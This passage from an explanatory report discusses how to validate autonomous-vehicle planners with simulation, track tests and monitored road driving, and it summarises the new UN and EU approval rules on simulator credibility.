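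The method also detected a false cue planted by the researchers, which a comparison of outputs missed. But which generator came out best often depended on how the decisive evidence was found. Training generators to preserve the evidence brought no significant improvement over ordinary training.

This is a sensible check to add, but it can't replace a comparison of driving results. Safaei and colleagues tested still images and haven't shown that a difference in evidence predicts a wrong verdict on the road. For a forecasting model, a similar check could be to move an oncoming car's wheels slightly towards the line in both settings and see whether the forecast changes by the same amount.

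### What is harder about abnormal cases

Engineers may have only a few recordings of a car crossing the centre line to check a simulation against, and those recordings may not include the response they want to test.

#### Other road users

Many simulated road users follow a fixed path, which can make a test too harsh or too lenient. If the ego vehicle brakes hard for an oncoming car, a vehicle behind it on a fixed path will run into it, even if a real driver would have stopped. If the test ignores collisions from behind, it does not penalize unnecessary braking.

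A driver model that reacts is better than one that doesn't, but a model that matches people in normal traffic may respond faster than they would in an emergency. When two cars brake equally hard from the same speed, the gap between them must be at least as long as the distance the rear car covers before its driver responds. Older estimates put response time at 0.7 seconds for an expected event and 1.5 seconds for a surprise, which at 20 metres per second require gaps of 14 and 30 metres. If the gap is 20 metres, a simulated driver with the faster response stops in time but a surprised human doesn't, so an emergency stop that looks safe in simulation would cause a crash on the road.

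*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter standard from earlier research, which requires simulated traffic to match real traffic in crash rates, crash types and near misses, as well as in speeds and following distances. Applying this standard would reveal simulated drivers who are too skilled, but matching totals wouldn't show that the drivers respond correctly to a particular manoeuvre.

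The collision avoidance model of Schumann and colleagues would be a good choice for simulating the other driver, since they compared it with how people behaved in driving simulator conflicts. But an active inference planner might predict that driver unusually well because it shares assumptions with the model. Testers could avoid this by using several unrelated driver models or by having people control the other cars.

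#### Situations nobody programmed

A simulator can vary only what its designers have described. In the study by Fremont and colleagues, the pedestrian always walked in a straight line at 1 metre per second. None of the 1,294 versions included a pedestrian who turned back or a second person who followed.

Generative world models can produce unscripted events, but they have their own limits, including survivorship bias. Reports of real incidents, such as San Francisco's power cut, can supply some of the situations missing from simulations.

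#### Models tuned to the simulator

Developers often train and tune a driving model in the same simulator they later use to test it, which could favour predictive models in particular. If every drifting car in the simulator follows the same smooth curve, a predictive model can learn that curve and easily avoid the car. A model that only reacts benefits much less from this regularity. The predictive model would perform better in the simulator but might lose its advantage with real drivers, whose paths vary more.

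Researchers can freeze both models and run them in a second simulator with different vehicle physics and driver models. If the advantage disappears, it probably depended on the first simulator. If it remains, the result is encouraging but not conclusive, because Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that agreement between simulators doesn't imply agreement with physical tests. For example, drivers in both simulators might always brake in a straight line.

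### When a ranking survives

A simulator that gets crash rates wrong can still identify the better of two models. Let r be a model's real crash rate in a set of encounters. Let m be the share of real crashes that the simulator misses, and f the share of safe encounters in which it invents one. Then

simulated crash rate = r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f = f + r(1 − m − f)

If m and f are the same for both models and add up to less than 1, the model with the higher real crash rate also has the higher simulated one. This is why the reckless planner in the earlier example still had more simulated collisions than the careful one, although the gap shrank. If m or f differs between the models, the order can reverse:

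| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real crash rate | 10% | 20% |
| Simulated, with m = 30% and f = 5% for both | 11.5% | 18% |
| Simulated, with m = 80% for model B only | 11.5% | 8% |

The miniature car tests may be a real example of simulation ranking two systems in the wrong order. On the harder course, the depth-sensor system did far better in simulation, but the camera system did better in reality, with no failures in five runs against four in eight. A difference this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time, so it isn't certain that the camera system was better. But nothing in the simulation results suggested that it might be, because the simulator's images were misleading for the camera system and its depth readings were too clean for the depth-sensor system.

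Rankings are therefore most trustworthy when the two models depend on the simulator in the same way. This is roughly true when comparing a planner with and without epistemic value, using the same sensors and forecasts, but not when comparing a camera-based world model with a lidar-based planner.

Simulation can only partly show whether planners with forecasts do better than planners without them. Giving both the same sensors removes one source of bias, but simulated road users who are too predictable still favor the planner that forecasts. Testers should repeat the comparison with a range of plausible driver models and report whether the ranking changes. If it does, the simulation hasn't shown which planner is better, however many runs it includes.

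### From simulation to monitored driving

To validate the simulator for the oncoming-car test, engineers could first compare its braking distances, sensor readings and computing delays with measurements from the real car under the test's conditions. They would then run all the simulated cases and record a prediction for each one before any physical test.

The next step is to repeat a sample of the cases physically, with several runs of each. The sample should include randomly chosen passes and failures as well as cases near the boundary between the two. Repeating only dramatic failures would show how often the real car copes where the simulated one failed, but not how often it fails where the simulated one passed. Mixed reality suits the most dangerous cases because the real car can swerve around a virtual oncoming car on an empty track. Testers can then check some of the slower cases with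 soft dummies and inflatable cars instead of virtual objects.

Testers can also correct the simulator's estimates with paired results, by repeating a random sample of the simulated cases on a track. Suppose a model crashes in 12% of 2,000 simulated cases, and testers repeat 50 of the 2,000 on a track. In those 50 cases, the model crashes seven times in simulation (14%) and nine times on the track (18%). The simulated rate is 4 points too low in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 2,000 cases is 12 + 4 = 16%. If simulation and track disagreed on only two of the 50 cases, the margin of error is about 6 points, compared with 11 from the track results alone. With more disagreements, the simulation reduces the margin less. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite a method called Sim2Val that uses paired measurements in a related way.

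Track tests have a reality gap too. Some tracks use artificial rain, which can vary across the test area and be lighter than intended. Xia and colleagues report that a setting of 50 millimetres per hour at one German facility produced an average of about 31, so a car that passes in "heavy rain" there may have faced considerably lighter rain. Dummies and soft cars also follow fixed paths, so a track test may misrepresent how people react in the same way a simulator does.

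Engineers can test those assumptions by monitoring cars on public roads, starting with a limited number in a restricted area. If the operator records every encounter, not just the crashes, it can check whether the simulator would have predicted what the other drivers did. Changing the driving software, the sensors or the simulator can make earlier comparisons out of date, so engineers need to repeat the affected ones.

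### What the UN and EU rules require

New UN rules follow a similar sequence. The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted its first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers will have to make a documented case that their system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor and report on it once it is in use. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers' test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria. A parallel set of global rules requires virtual, track and real-world testing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

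The regulation isn't in force yet. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the countries and other parties to the underlying agreement of it. The regulation takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027.

To establish a simulator's credibility, earlier UN guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and having manufacturers justify any claim that goes beyond the situations compared. If a simulator matches track results for a vehicle approaching a pedestrian at 30 km/h, its results for a head-on conflict at 80 km/h would need further support. Lambertenghi and colleagues say researchers still have to turn such aims into measurable limits, including how much virtual and physical results may differ for a given claim.

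The EU has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. A manufacturer that relies on simulation must show what its simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, and that its data and algorithms are sound. It must also show that its staff can use the simulator properly and that the simulator suits its purpose. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026, mainly to add requirements for automated valet parking, but did not change the provisions on simulation.

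The UN group is planning a second phase of work for 2026 to 2028. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission gave the group an overview of the testing and credibility provisions in October, including items not addressed in the first versions.
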